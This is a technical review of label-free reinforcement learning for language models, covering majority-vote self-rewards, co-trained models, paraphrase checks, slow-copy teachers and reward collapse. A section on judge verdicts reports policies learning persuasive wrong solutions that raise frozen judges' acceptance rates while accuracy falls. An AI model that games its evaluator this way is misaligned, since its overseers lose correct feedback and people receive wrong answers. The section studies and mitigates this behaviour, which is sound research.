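Only the frozen model leaves a single rule for answering that earns full reward, and that rule includes all the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong on one of the four prompts, a policy that answers all four correctly gets an average reward of 0.75, while a policy that copies the mistake gets 1. Freezing the model can also make training less effective. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that the starting model produced much less of the useful update than current votes did, even when its votes were nearly as accurate.

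A co-trained model avoids that staleness but again lets many rules earn full reward. At any moment, each model earns the most reward by following the other's rule. There are 100 million possible pairs of rules, and in 10,000 of them the two models follow the same rule. Both models get full reward in all 10,000, so the reward can't distinguish the correct pair from the other 9,999.

Which rule a scheme reaches depends on where the models start and how training changes them, so these counts are not probabilities. A scheme with 10,000 fully rewarded rules could still reliably reach the correct one from a good start, and a scheme with 100 could reliably reach a bad one.

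### Two models that label each other

For a co-trained pair, Yang and colleagues work out the motion. Models A and B answer the same question, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of being right. Each model's majority vote becomes the other's label. With equal learning rates and equal group sizes, the probabilities change at the average rates

$$\dot p_A = q(p_A)\,\phi(p_B), \qquad \dot p_B = q(p_B)\,\phi(p_A)$$

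The factor $q$ is always positive and sets how fast the model changes. The factor $\phi$ is twice the chance that a majority vote is right, minus one, so it is positive when that chance is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. Model A improves when B is more likely right than wrong, regardless of which answer A is more likely to give, and the same holds for B with the roles reversed.

If both models start above 1/2, both improve, and if both start below it, both get worse. The interesting case is disagreement, where one starts above 1/2 and the other below. The better model pulls the worse one up while the worse one pulls it down, and the outcome depends on which of them reaches 1/2 first. Theorem 1 gives the answer:

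- If $p_A + p_B > 1$, both models end up always right.
- If $p_A + p_B < 1$, both end up always wrong.
- If the sum is exactly 1, both approach 1/2, though in practice the smallest disturbance would tip them one way or the other.

The proof uses a quantity that stays constant during training. Define

$$F(p) = \int_{1/2}^{p} \frac{\phi(u)}{q(u)}\,du$$

Then $F(p_A)-F(p_B)$ never changes, because the two models' contributions to its rate of change cancel. $F$ is zero at 1/2 and rises equally on both sides, so a larger $F$ means a probability farther from 1/2. Whichever model starts closer to 1/2 therefore stays closer. The other model cannot reach 1/2 first, so the closer model is the one that changes sides.

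Suppose A starts with a 0.9 probability of answering correctly and B with 0.2. Trained alone, A would become always right and B always wrong. When they train together, B starts closer to 0.5 than A does, and their probabilities sum to 1.1. With three rollouts per group, B at first rises almost four times as fast as A falls. By the time B reaches 0.5, A has fallen only to about 0.86. From then on, each gives the other mostly correct labels, and both probabilities rise to 1.

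If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, A is closer to the middle this time, and the sum is 0.9. A falls to 50% while B has risen only to about 32%, and both then fall to zero. Trained alone on its own votes, A would again have reached the right answer and B would again have failed, so pairing causes A's failure here.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a favourable mixture of questions. On half of them, the two models start with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 of answering correctly, and on the other half these are reversed. Each model would end at 50% accuracy if trained alone, but both reach 100% when trained together. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.3, each model still reaches 50% alone, but both fall to 0% together.

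Under the paper's theorem, training the two models together enlarges the set of starting points from which both become correct, but it enlarges the set from which both become wrong by the same amount. Each possible pair of starting probabilities is a point in a square. When the models train separately, both end up correct in one quarter of the square, both end up wrong in another quarter, and only one ends up correct in the remaining half. Training them together divides that half equally between the other two regions, so each grows from 1/4 to 1/2 of the square. If starting points were spread evenly over the square, average final accuracy would be 50% under either scheme.

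So the theorem supports pairing only if, in most cases where the models disagree, the better model is more confident in the right answer than the worse one is in a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues' paired models did beat self-trained ones in most comparisons, but the theorem could explain that result only when combined with measurements of where the models started on each question.

Equal learning rates matter too. If B learned more slowly, it would have less time to recover before A's most frequent answer became wrong. If B were frozen, A's starting accuracy would not matter. A frozen B at 20% would drive A's accuracy on that question to zero, even if A began at 90%. The pair starting at 90% and 20% succeeds only because B is learning as well.

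### What the two-model theorem leaves out

The theorem treats all wrong answers as the same answer, so two models that are both wrong always count as agreeing. In practice, they often give different wrong answers. In the MATH comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were both wrong on 28.6% of problems but gave the same wrong answer on only 1.8%. Across all twelve pairings that Yang and colleagues measured, both models gave the same wrong answer on 1.8% to 5.2% of problems, and the rate was highest when Qwen2.5-7B was paired with itself.

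When the wrong answers differ, the theorem is too pessimistic, for the same reason that the single-model threshold of 1/2 is. It predicts that two models that are each right 30% of the time will fail together. But if each model spreads the remaining 70% evenly over seven wrong answers, a vote over many samples would usually pick the right answer, and both models would improve. However, the measured shares come from single answers before training. Votes could coincide more often than single answers do, and training the models to agree may turn scattered errors into shared ones.

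The theorem follows average updates, but real votes vary, so chance presumably also affects the outcome for pairs that start close to the boundary, as Hwang and colleagues found for two nearly level answers. The proof makes the same simplifying assumptions as the single-model proof. One of them, an odd number of rollouts, does not matter for outside labels, because a vote over 12 rollouts with random tie-breaking is right exactly as often as a vote over 11.

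A more serious simplification is that the theorem covers one question at a time. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that, in a real batch, almost all of the change in a model's output on any one question comes from the other questions. A question on which the pair starts at 0.6 and 0.3 therefore need not end badly if the labels on other questions push the shared parameters in a useful direction.

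The same paper shows that if each reward is wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$ and keeps its direction. This factor is again $J$, here applied to a whole batch. Errors that share a direction don't cancel, so an outside labeller that consistently makes the same error, such as dropping a minus sign, could do more harm than a less accurate one whose errors are unrelated.

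Shared parameters also spread a constant answer from question to question in Ding's model, and an outside label should help there. For example, half the questions might favour answer A and the other half answer B, each with probability 60%. If a chance shift in the shared parameters then raises the probability of A on every question, the first half might favour A at 65% and the second half B at only 55%. With three rollouts and self-agreement, the average push towards A on the first half is then almost three times the push towards B on the second, so the shift grows.

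If fixed labels matching each question's original favourite replace the votes, groups split 68% of the time in the first half and 74% in the second. Only split groups produce updates, so the push towards B is now slightly the stronger of the two, and the shift shrinks. Ding did not model outside labels, so this is an extrapolation from the same equations. It applies to labels that stay fixed and are balanced between the answers. A labeller biased towards 0 would supply the common push itself, and a slow copy or a co-trained partner could acquire that bias later.

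### An independent answer and a judge's verdict

All the labellers considered so far work out their own answer without reading the policy's response. Many training schemes instead show the response to a second language model and ask whether it is correct. Even if this judge has frozen weights and shares nothing with the policy, its verdict depends on text that the policy writes, so the policy can raise its reward by writing wrong solutions that are more persuasive.

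Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with GRPO against frozen judges, which saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the reference answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points, while the judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% as its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

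One accepted solution correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

Training the larger policy on true answers with the same recipe raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the recipe could produce gains, but it did not do so with the judges' rewards. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with true answers, so its flat scores under the judges are weaker evidence against them. Late in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 99% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, while a stronger 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 47%.

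*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts with independent answers. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was trained on the resulting preferences. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which is the $J$ of Rad and colleagues, fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so training had removed most of the reward's information about correctness.

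Adding judges that all read the same persuasive text did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, even though it accepted an answer only if all three agreed.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to answer first. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject the response if in doubt. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's response. When it solved the problems without seeing the response, $J$ was 0.96 both before and after the policy's training.

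Zhou's Proposition 1 explains the low figure. A labeller that answers independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most its own error rate on the questions the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it answered them itself, so the bound is about 7%. The 71.9% false-positive rate under the recompute instruction is far above this, so the judge can't have been answering independently.

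The bound is loose when the two sources have correlated errors, because the labeller is then least accurate on the questions where the policy needs correcting. Zhou's setting was favourable in this respect because the labeller solved 93% of problems, while the policy, which was prevented from reasoning, solved about 20%. Two equally capable models would offer much less protection. In a separate programming test, when a 1.7-billion-parameter judge had to commit to an answer first, it overestimated the quality of the solutions it selected slightly more, because most of its own solutions were wrong. An 8-billion-parameter judge overestimated less.

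When Zhou used the independent answers as the training reward, the labeller approved none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy barely changed.

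## Does rewording the question stop the collapse?

An independent answer is a better check than a judge's verdict, but it usually requires a second model. The paraphrase check avoids this by having the policy answer a reworded version of the same question. This kept training stable on one mathematics dataset but failed on a harder one, so rewording alone does not reliably prevent collapse.

### Swapping the votes

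*Co-Reward* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the *Co-rewarding* paper, introduced the method that later versions call Co-rewarding-I. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every question but supplies no answers. It is instructed to give each question new wording and a new real-world setting while keeping the mathematics and answer the same. For example, the equation 1/2 + 1/x = 5/6 becomes a problem about two pipes filling a tank.

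Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts on the original question and eight on the reworded one.
2. A majority vote within each group gives two pseudo-labels.
3. Each rollout on the original earns 1 if it matches the reworded question's label, and each rollout on the reworded question earns 1 if it matches the original's label.
4. GRPO computes the advantages separately within each group and updates the policy on both.

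The swap can only make a difference on questions where the two votes give different answers, because otherwise each group receives the same label it would have received from its own vote.

Suppose the correct answer is 142. On the original question, five rollouts end in 0 and three in 142. On the reworded question, seven end in 142 and one in 0. Yang and colleagues' update rule gives the change in the log-odds of 142 for each wording, in multiples of the learning rate.

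| Question | Each group uses its own vote | Groups swap votes |
|---|---|---|
| Original (three of eight correct) | −0.48 | +0.48 |
| Reworded (seven of eight correct) | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Sum | −0.15 | +0.15 |

When each group uses its own vote, the model's answers to the two wordings diverge. The more evenly split group gets the larger update, so the sum of the two updates favours 0. Swapping the votes brings the answers closer together, and the sum then favours 142, which has the more decisive majority and happens to be correct here. If 0 and 142 traded places in both groups, the votes would still differ, but the sum after swapping would favour 0 by the same 0.15.

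The method therefore depends on the policy repeating correct answers more often than wrong ones when the question is reworded. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this premise for the paraphrase reward in *Self-Harmony* and found that language models repeated correct answers across wordings much more consistently than wrong ones. The check should therefore remove many mistakes that depend on phrasing, but it cannot remove a mistake the policy makes under both phrasings. Zhang and colleagues concede that the policy still produces both labels.

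### Stable on MATH, collapsed on DAPO-14k

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset and tracked accuracy on its 5,000 test problems. Accuracy stayed stable with the paraphrase check, while several majority-voting runs collapsed. The paraphrase runs lasted 170 to 220 updates of 128 questions each, roughly three to four passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues had seen self-agreement training collapse on MATH after two passes, so the new runs were long enough to be informative about collapse, although the two set-ups differed.

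On a sample of 500 training problems, 100 from each of five difficulty levels, majority-vote pseudo-labels became less accurate during ordinary self-agreement training, especially on harder problems. With the paraphrase check, label accuracy stayed stable at every level. One published curve overstates that accuracy by counting a pair as correct if either vote is right, but the separate curves for the two wordings were also stable.

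On DAPO-14k, a set of 14,109 harder problems, validation accuracy collapsed despite the check.

The check's advantage is smaller in the benchmark scores than in the MATH training curves. After training on MATH, all six models scored higher on MATH500 with the check than with majority voting, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points, but two of them scored lower on the AMC competition problems. These comparisons understate the difference at the end of training because they use majority-vote scores from before collapse. For example, the main results list pre-collapse scores for the Qwen3-4B-Base run on DAPO-14k that ended in boxed zeros.

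Results were mixed on a third training set, the 7,000 problems of Open-RS. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the check scored lower than majority voting on MATH500 (72.8% against 76.0%) but higher on GSM8K (83.9% against 64.1%).

The GSM8K results in these experiments are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base at 27.8% on this set of grade-school math problems, while Wang and colleagues measured it at 84.8%. Much of the improvement Zhang and colleagues report after training may therefore come from the model learning to put its answers in the format their grader accepts.

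The check may also narrow the range of answers a policy tries, which would leave later training fewer correct answers to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on 83 AMC problems and sampled 64 answers to each. Average accuracy was 45.8% with the check and 44.4% with majority voting. But the share of problems with at least one correct answer was 73.5% with the check, compared with 85.5% with majority voting and 75.9% before training. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the two methods differed by about one point on this measure.

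### Is it the swap or the extra questions?

A policy trained with the check trains on two versions of every question, which could help even without exchanging labels between them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues also ran majority voting on the originals and rewrites together, taking each version's labels from its own vote. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH.

| Training method | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
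|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, originals only | 79.8 | 89.76 |
| Majority voting, rewrites only | 79.2 | 91.51 |
| Majority voting, both | 80.2 | 93.48 |
| Paraphrase check | 81.2 | 93.70 |

The one-point lead on MATH500 is five questions out of 500, and the lead on GSM8K is about three out of 1,319. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, majority voting on both versions beat the check on GSM8K. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues credit the exchange of labels with "the crucial gains", but on GSM8K the table shows nearly all of the improvement without it.

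Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison while training on MATH500 itself, with the policy rewording the questions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 77.3% when each version of a question kept its own vote and 76.5% when the versions swapped votes. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were 79.0% and 78.4%. These are averages over the last three evaluations, so the runs without swapping had not collapsed by the end either.

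Together, the two ablations show no clear effect of swapping on accuracy before collapse. Zhang and colleagues also argue that extra data doesn't cure the instability of majority voting, and scores from before collapse can't refute that. The case for the swap therefore depends on the training curves, which support it on MATH but count against it on DAPO-14k.

### Two explanations for the failure

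Zhang and colleagues suggest that the DAPO-14k rewrites were too similar to the originals. They used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to score both versions of each question on three qualities, and reported how much the scores differed.

| Quality | MATH | DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|
| Background richness | 4.91% | 4.65% |
| Vocabulary complexity | 4.79% | 1.95% |
| Sentence complexity | 9.05% | 4.19% |

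Less varied wording could plausibly weaken the check, because more similar prompts should produce more similar mistakes. But background richness changed almost equally in the two datasets, and none of the three scores measures whether the policy's answers changed. The policy can make the same mistake on a rewrite with longer sentences. The share of questions on which the two votes differ would be a more direct measure, since the swap has no effect when the votes agree.

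Rewording the question can fail to stop the collapse because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions, such as a constant 0, still earns full reward, however inventive the rewrites are. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, classifies the method as a consensus reward, a type it says offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

The paraphrase check slows the growth of a shared wrong answer while that answer is rare, but has almost no effect once it is common. Suppose that on a hard question each rollout has a 15% chance of ending in 0 under either wording, and that no two of the other answers match. By the same update rule, the average push towards 0 is 0.154 times the learning rate under self-agreement and 0.110 times under the paraphrase check, a reduction of 29%. Once half the rollouts end in 0, the figures are 0.454 and 0.449,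 a reduction of 1%.

The structural explanation doesn't by itself account for the difference between the datasets, because the same weakness exists on MATH. The difficulty of the questions probably contributes. Majority votes from the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base were right on only about 25% of DAPO-14k questions, whereas that model solved 71.2% of MATH500. When questions are hard, the model's answers are more scattered, so a repeated 0 can more easily win both votes. The DAPO-14k runs also lasted 300 to 330 updates, compared with 170 to 220 on MATH. If the check only delays collapse, some of the stable MATH runs may have ended too soon to show it.

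The two explanations are compatible, since weak rewording can lead to collapse only if a shared wrong answer still earns reward. They differ on whether stronger rewording would be enough to prevent collapse. Researchers could test this by making light and heavy rewrites of both datasets and training on each of the four versions for the same number of updates, at least 330. If insufficient variety caused the failure, heavy rewrites should keep DAPO-14k stable, and light ones should make MATH less stable. If the structural weakness is enough to cause collapse, DAPO-14k should still collapse under heavy rewriting, perhaps later, with the model giving unrelated questions the same answer under both wordings. Training on DAPO-14k questions that match MATH in difficulty would show how much of the contrast between the datasets comes from difficulty. Until someone runs these tests, the structural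 explanation is stronger, because it follows from the reward's definition and doesn't depend on scores for writing style.

### How good must the rewrites be?

Small models often fail to produce usable rewrites. Zhang and colleagues had three models rewrite the 7,500 MATH questions and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each rewritten set.

| Rewriting model | Usable rewrites | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
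|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7,498 (99.97%) | 81.2 | 93.70 | 15.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,477 (99.69%) | 79.2 | 92.72 | 14.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,060 (27.47%) | 78.2 | 87.41 | 12.81 |

With the smallest rewriter, the check did worse than plain majority voting on the original questions, which scored 79.8% on MATH500 and 89.76% on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the loss of training data. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the number of rewrites and the model that wrote them. Training on a random 2,060 of the 32-billion-parameter model's rewrites would separate the two effects.

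The result for Qwen3-8B is more encouraging for the method's long-term use. With a rewriter the same size as the policy, the score dropped two points on MATH500 and about one on GSM8K, so a developer training the largest available model might not need a larger one to reword its questions.

A usable rewrite can still have a different answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving two strong models both versions of GSM8K questions. GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the originals correctly but 87.3% of the rewrites, and gave the same answer to both versions 88.7% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's results were nearly identical. Some of the disagreements may come from rewrites that are harder, but they also show examples in which the rewriting changed the problem. The tested rewrites came from a trained policy instructed to be creative, so Qwen3-32B's rewrites may be more faithful.

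Rewrites that change a question's correct answer add noise to the labels and also favor a policy that always gives the same answer. If 11% of rewrites had a different answer, a policy that solved every question correctly would earn an average reward of about 0.89, while one that always answered 0 would still earn 1. Bolder rewriting might expose more mistakes that depend on phrasing, but it widens this gap whenever it changes the correct answer.

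### An outside test and a different voting rule

Wang and colleagues also reran the paraphrase check against majority voting on five models and six benchmarks, training on each benchmark's own questions without the answers. They used rewriters of the same size as the policy and gave every method a similar number of rollouts. The check scored higher than majority voting in 13 of the 30 settings, lower in 16, and the same in one.

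It scored higher on GSM8K for all five models and on MATH500 for four. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it scored lower for all five, by as much as 15 points with Qwen3-8B-Base. Science questions may be harder to move into a new setting without changing their meaning, and a letter answer is useless as a label if the rewrite drops or reorders the options. Wang and colleagues' own method rewrote one multiple-choice question about quantum matrices as a scene from a play and dropped the options.

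They also marked five paraphrase-check runs and three majority-voting runs whose accuracy fell well below its peak. Four of the five paraphrase-check runs were on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark, and the fifth was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500. These declines may not be full reward collapses, and the researchers who ran the test were promoting a competing method. Even so, the results don't support the idea that swapping votes makes training more stable in general.

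The competing method, Self-Harmony, asks the policy to reword each question and solve its own version. It then gives both groups the same pseudo-label, the answer with the highest harmonic mean

$$\frac{2p_0p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the answer's shares of the rollouts on the original and reworded questions. Suppose there are 16 rollouts on each version. The answer 0 appears ten times on the original and once on the rewrite, while 142 appears five times on each. A pooled vote would choose 0 by 11 to 10. The harmonic mean is about 0.11 for 0 and 0.31 for 142, so Self-Harmony chooses 142.

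This rule avoids a weakness of the swap, which would have rewarded an answer that won the vote on one version of the question even if it was rare on the other. Self-Harmony came first or tied for first in 28 of the 30 settings, and none of its runs declined markedly. Poor rewriting also did little harm. On questions where the initial majority was correct, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 96.5% with rewrites from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 98.4% with rewrites from a 14-billion-parameter one.

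It is an open question whether Self-Harmony would avoid collapse under the conditions in which the paraphrase check failed. Self-Harmony's mathematics training sets had 30 to 1,319 problems, far fewer than DAPO-14k, and experiments and Ding's model both suggest that small sets are less prone to collapse onto one answer. The method's labels also grew closer to those of a pooled vote as the policy became more confident, so the harmonic mean affected the labels mostly early in training.

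The theorem behind the harmonic mean assumes that the correct answer is equally likely under both wordings, while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. It also requires $p_0+p_1<1$ for every answer, which rules out any answer that averages at least half the rollouts across the two wordings. Wang and colleagues call the excluded case trivial because majority voting can solve it, but voting solves it only if the dominant answer is correct. If the model answers 0 in 90% of rollouts under both wordings, the harmonic mean for 0 is 0.9, and 0 becomes the label.

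## Does a slower copy of the same model stop the collapse?

Labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy kept training stable on the dataset where training with the paraphrase check collapsed. Zhang and colleagues call this method Co-rewarding-II. It clearly stays stable longer than majority voting, but their longest runs had only about 330 updates, and a constant answer can still earn full reward once the copy has caught up with the policy. It is therefore not yet known whether the slow copy prevents collapse or only delays it.

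### A teacher that trails the policy

The slow copy acts as a teacher. It starts out identical to the policy, and each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts on each question.
2. The teacher's weights move a small distance towards the policy's.
3. The teacher produces eight rollouts on the same question, and their majority answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each policy rollout earns 1 if it matches that label, and GRPO updates the policy.

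The reward never trains the teacher directly. The teacher replaces the frozen starting model as the reference for GRPO's drift penalty. That avoids loading another model but doubles the number of rollouts per question. It also weakens the limit on drift, because the penalty now measures the policy's distance from recent versions of itself instead of from the starting model.

The teacher's weights $\tilde\theta$ follow the policy's weights $\theta$ according to

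$$\tilde\theta_k=\alpha_k\,\tilde\theta_{k-1}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k,\qquad \alpha_k=1-\frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}-\alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

where $k$ is the current step, $K$ is the total number of steps, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of itself that the teacher keeps. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{start}}$ to 0.99 and $\alpha_{\text{end}}$ to 0.9999. The teacher therefore replaces about 1% of itself per step at first and almost nothing by the end.

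The product of all the $\alpha_k$ is the share of the final teacher that still comes from the starting model. The table lists this share for runs of different lengths. Zhang and colleagues' runs lasted from 100 steps on Open-RS to 330 on DAPO-14k. The last row is hypothetical.

| Steps in the run | Starting weights left at the end (%) | Teacher replaced in the second half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.1 | 8.4 |
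| 200 | 37.2 | 16.3 |
| 300 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 59.3 |

In a 300-step run, the remaining 53.9% of the final teacher comes from the policy's weights during the first half. The last 100 steps replace only 8% of the teacher, so it is nearly frozen by then.

The paper's formula, as printed, runs from 0.9901 to 1. If the schedule ran exactly from 0.99 to 0.9999, the 300-step figures would change to 22.0% and 24.6%. The pseudocode updates the teacher inside the loop over questions. Followed literally, with 128 questions per batch, it would replace 72% of the teacher in the first step and leave almost no delay. The table assumes one update per step, as the equation's step index suggests.

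### What the delay prevents

Self-agreement rewards a bad answer as soon as it wins the policy's own vote. If training on other questions has pushed the policy towards 0 on a question it used to answer with 142, 0 soon wins that vote and earns the reward. A teacher that still votes for 142 rewards 142 instead, which pushes the policy back towards its earlier answer.

The label becomes 0 only if the policy keeps answering 0 until the teacher does too, and for most of that time the reward discourages that answer. A brief drift towards 0 should therefore fade. A habit of answering 0 can survive if training on other questions keeps reinforcing it, or if the policy's rollouts on a question all give the same answer, because the label then has no effect.

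How long a habit must last before it wins the teacher's vote depends on how the teacher's answers change with its weights, and averaging two models' weights does not average their answers. Suppose the starting model answers 142 in 70% of rollouts and 0 in the rest, while the policy now answers 142 in only 1% and 0 in the rest. If the teacher's answers were a mixture of the two models' answers, 0 would win the vote once the policy made up 29% of the mixture. If the teacher's log-odds were instead a weighted average of the two models' log-odds, as they would be in a network whose log-odds changed in proportion to its weights, a 16% weight on the policy would be enough, because the policy is so confident in 0.

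A habit that began at the start of a 300-step run would make up 16% of the teacher after 18 steps and 29% after 35. A habit that began at step 200 would make up 8% by the end, too little to change the label under either assumption. The schedule therefore protects well against late habits but much less well against early ones. Large networks follow neither assumption exactly, so these step counts are only illustrative.

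### What the delay cannot correct

The teacher starts with all of the policy's mistakes. If the policy's most common answer to a question is wrong at the start, the teacher's first label is probably wrong too. The policy then moves towards that answer and the teacher follows. When the two-answer model of Yang and colleagues is applied to one question at a time, with log-odds averaged as above, the slow copy reaches the same answer as self-agreement.

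Any protection must then come from effects outside this model, mainly from reducing how much questions influence one another. The earlier extrapolation from Ding's equations suggested that labels that stay close to each question's original favourite answer should counteract a shift towards the same answer across questions. But if the shift lasts, the teacher shifts too, and its labels start to reward that answer.

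The slow copy does not remove the randomness of the vote either, because eight rollouts are a small sample whichever model produces them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, measured this randomness for four methods that take their labels from the current policy. They fixed one correct and one incorrect response to a question and grouped each with 100 different sets of 15 other responses. The same response earned a positive advantage in some groups and a negative one in others. Their remedy samples extra rollouts, recombines them into many possible groups and averages the resulting advantages. They also adapt it to labels from a slow copy. Averaging makes updates smaller on questions where the vote is close, but it cannot correct a teacher whose most likely answer is wrong.

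Once the slow-copy teacher matches the policy, the policy is rewarded for agreeing with a fresh vote over its own answers. Any fixed rule for answering, such as always answering 0, then earns full reward, as the earlier count of such rules showed.

### The precedent in image recognition

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of a slow teacher partly from BYOL and DINO, two methods for training image-recognition networks without labels. Both train a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different view of the same image, such as another crop. Training can collapse as it can with an agreement reward, because a network that gives every image the same output matches its copy perfectly.

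BYOL and DINO both combine the slow copy with another safeguard. BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a small network, the predictor, to the fast-learning side only. Training collapsed when they removed the predictor, even with the slow copy in place. DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in 2021, centres and sharpens the output of its slow copy, the teacher. Centring subtracts the teacher's average output over many images, so an output that it gives to every image loses its advantage. Centring alone would push the teacher towards spreading its output evenly over all the options, and sharpening counters this by concentrating the output on fewer of them.

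Co-rewarding-II has the slow copy but no counterpart to BYOL's predictor or DINO's centring. The analogy is loose, because BYOL and DINO compare continuous outputs and differentiate through the comparison, while GRPO only reinforces answers the policy has sampled. A language model also already answers many questions correctly when this training starts. Still, BYOL and DINO give no reason to expect a slow copy alone to be enough to prevent collapse.

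### Stable where rewording failed

Zhang and colleagues report that validation accuracy stayed stable with the slow copy for all six models trained on MATH and all three trained on DAPO-14k. On DAPO-14k, majority voting and the paraphrase check both collapsed, but with the slow copy the reward rose gradually, as it did with true answers.

The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO-14k. The majority-voting scores come from before its collapse.

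| Training method | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | AMC (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 73.4 | 64.06 | 40.81 | 9.17 |
| Paraphrase check | 73.8 | 75.89 | 43.83 | 10.63 |
| Slow copy | 77.8 | 91.89 | 48.49 | 14.27 |
| Slow copy and rewording | 79.2 | 90.45 | 48.95 | 15.10 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.14 | 52.86 | 20.63 |

Answer formatting may again explain much of the standout gain on GSM8K, since the slow copy beat even training on true answers there by almost seven points. MATH500 is a better guide, and there the slow copy scored 4.4 points above majority voting and 5.8 points below training on true answers. Its lead over majority voting was 2.0 points with Qwen3-8B-Base and 7.0 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

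After training on the easier MATH dataset, the slow copy scored 0.6 to 3.0 points higher than majority voting on MATH500 for five of the six models, and 0.8 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B.

Co-rewarding-III, in the fourth row of the table, combines the slow copy with rewording. The teacher answers both the original question and a reworded version, and its majority answer to each becomes the policy's label for the other. Compared with the slow copy alone, this raised MATH500 scores in five of the six comparisons Zhang and colleagues report but lowered GSM8K scores in four, so rewording adds little consistent benefit. It also doesn't help once the teacher gives the same answer to every question.

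### Would a frozen teacher do as well?

A teacher that is never updated cannot become more like the policy, so it eliminates the long-run risk of collapse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by turning off the teacher's updates. The table gives the MATH500 scores.

| Model and training set | Majority voting (%) | Frozen teacher (%) | Slow copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 79.8 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
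| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 42.8 | 45.0 | 49.8 |

Updating the teacher slowly instead of freezing it raised scores by 1.6 to 4.8 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better labels. With Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, the frozen teacher's pseudo-label accuracy stayed around 25%, as expected when the same model answers the same questions throughout, while the slow copy's accuracy rose steadily. This fits the finding in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that labels from the starting model lose much of their value as the policy changes.

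The comparison is confounded, though, because the teacher is also the reference model for the drift penalty. Freezing it fixes the labels but also holds the policy closer to the starting model. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a run with separate teacher and reference models would settle it.

Shafayat and colleagues had already tried fixed labels and judged them more favourably. They stored majority votes from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained the same model against them. Training was much more stable than with self-agreement and reached comparable accuracy. They concluded that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can cause instability.

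The two results can be reconciled. Shafayat and colleagues compared fixed labels with self-agreement, and in the table above the frozen teacher also scores about as well as majority voting, or slightly better. Neither study found that fixed labels did much worse than self-agreement does before it collapses. Only Zhang and colleagues tested a slowly moving teacher, which gained a few extra points. That gain is the argument for accepting the risk that the teacher will eventually follow the policy in giving a constant answer.

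### A less favourable rerun

The delay holds back good changes as well as bad ones, because a newly learned correct answer must also persist before it can become the label. This drawback should be easiest to see where majority voting is unlikely to collapse. When Zhang and colleagues trained directly on 83 AMC problems, slow-copy training gave lower average accuracy than majority voting, 41.6% against 44.4% with Qwen2.5-7B and 49.3% against 51.4% with Qwen3-8B-Base. But it kept a wider range of answers. With 64 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B-Base found at least one correct answer on 91.6% of problems after slow-copy training, compared with 85.5% after majority voting.

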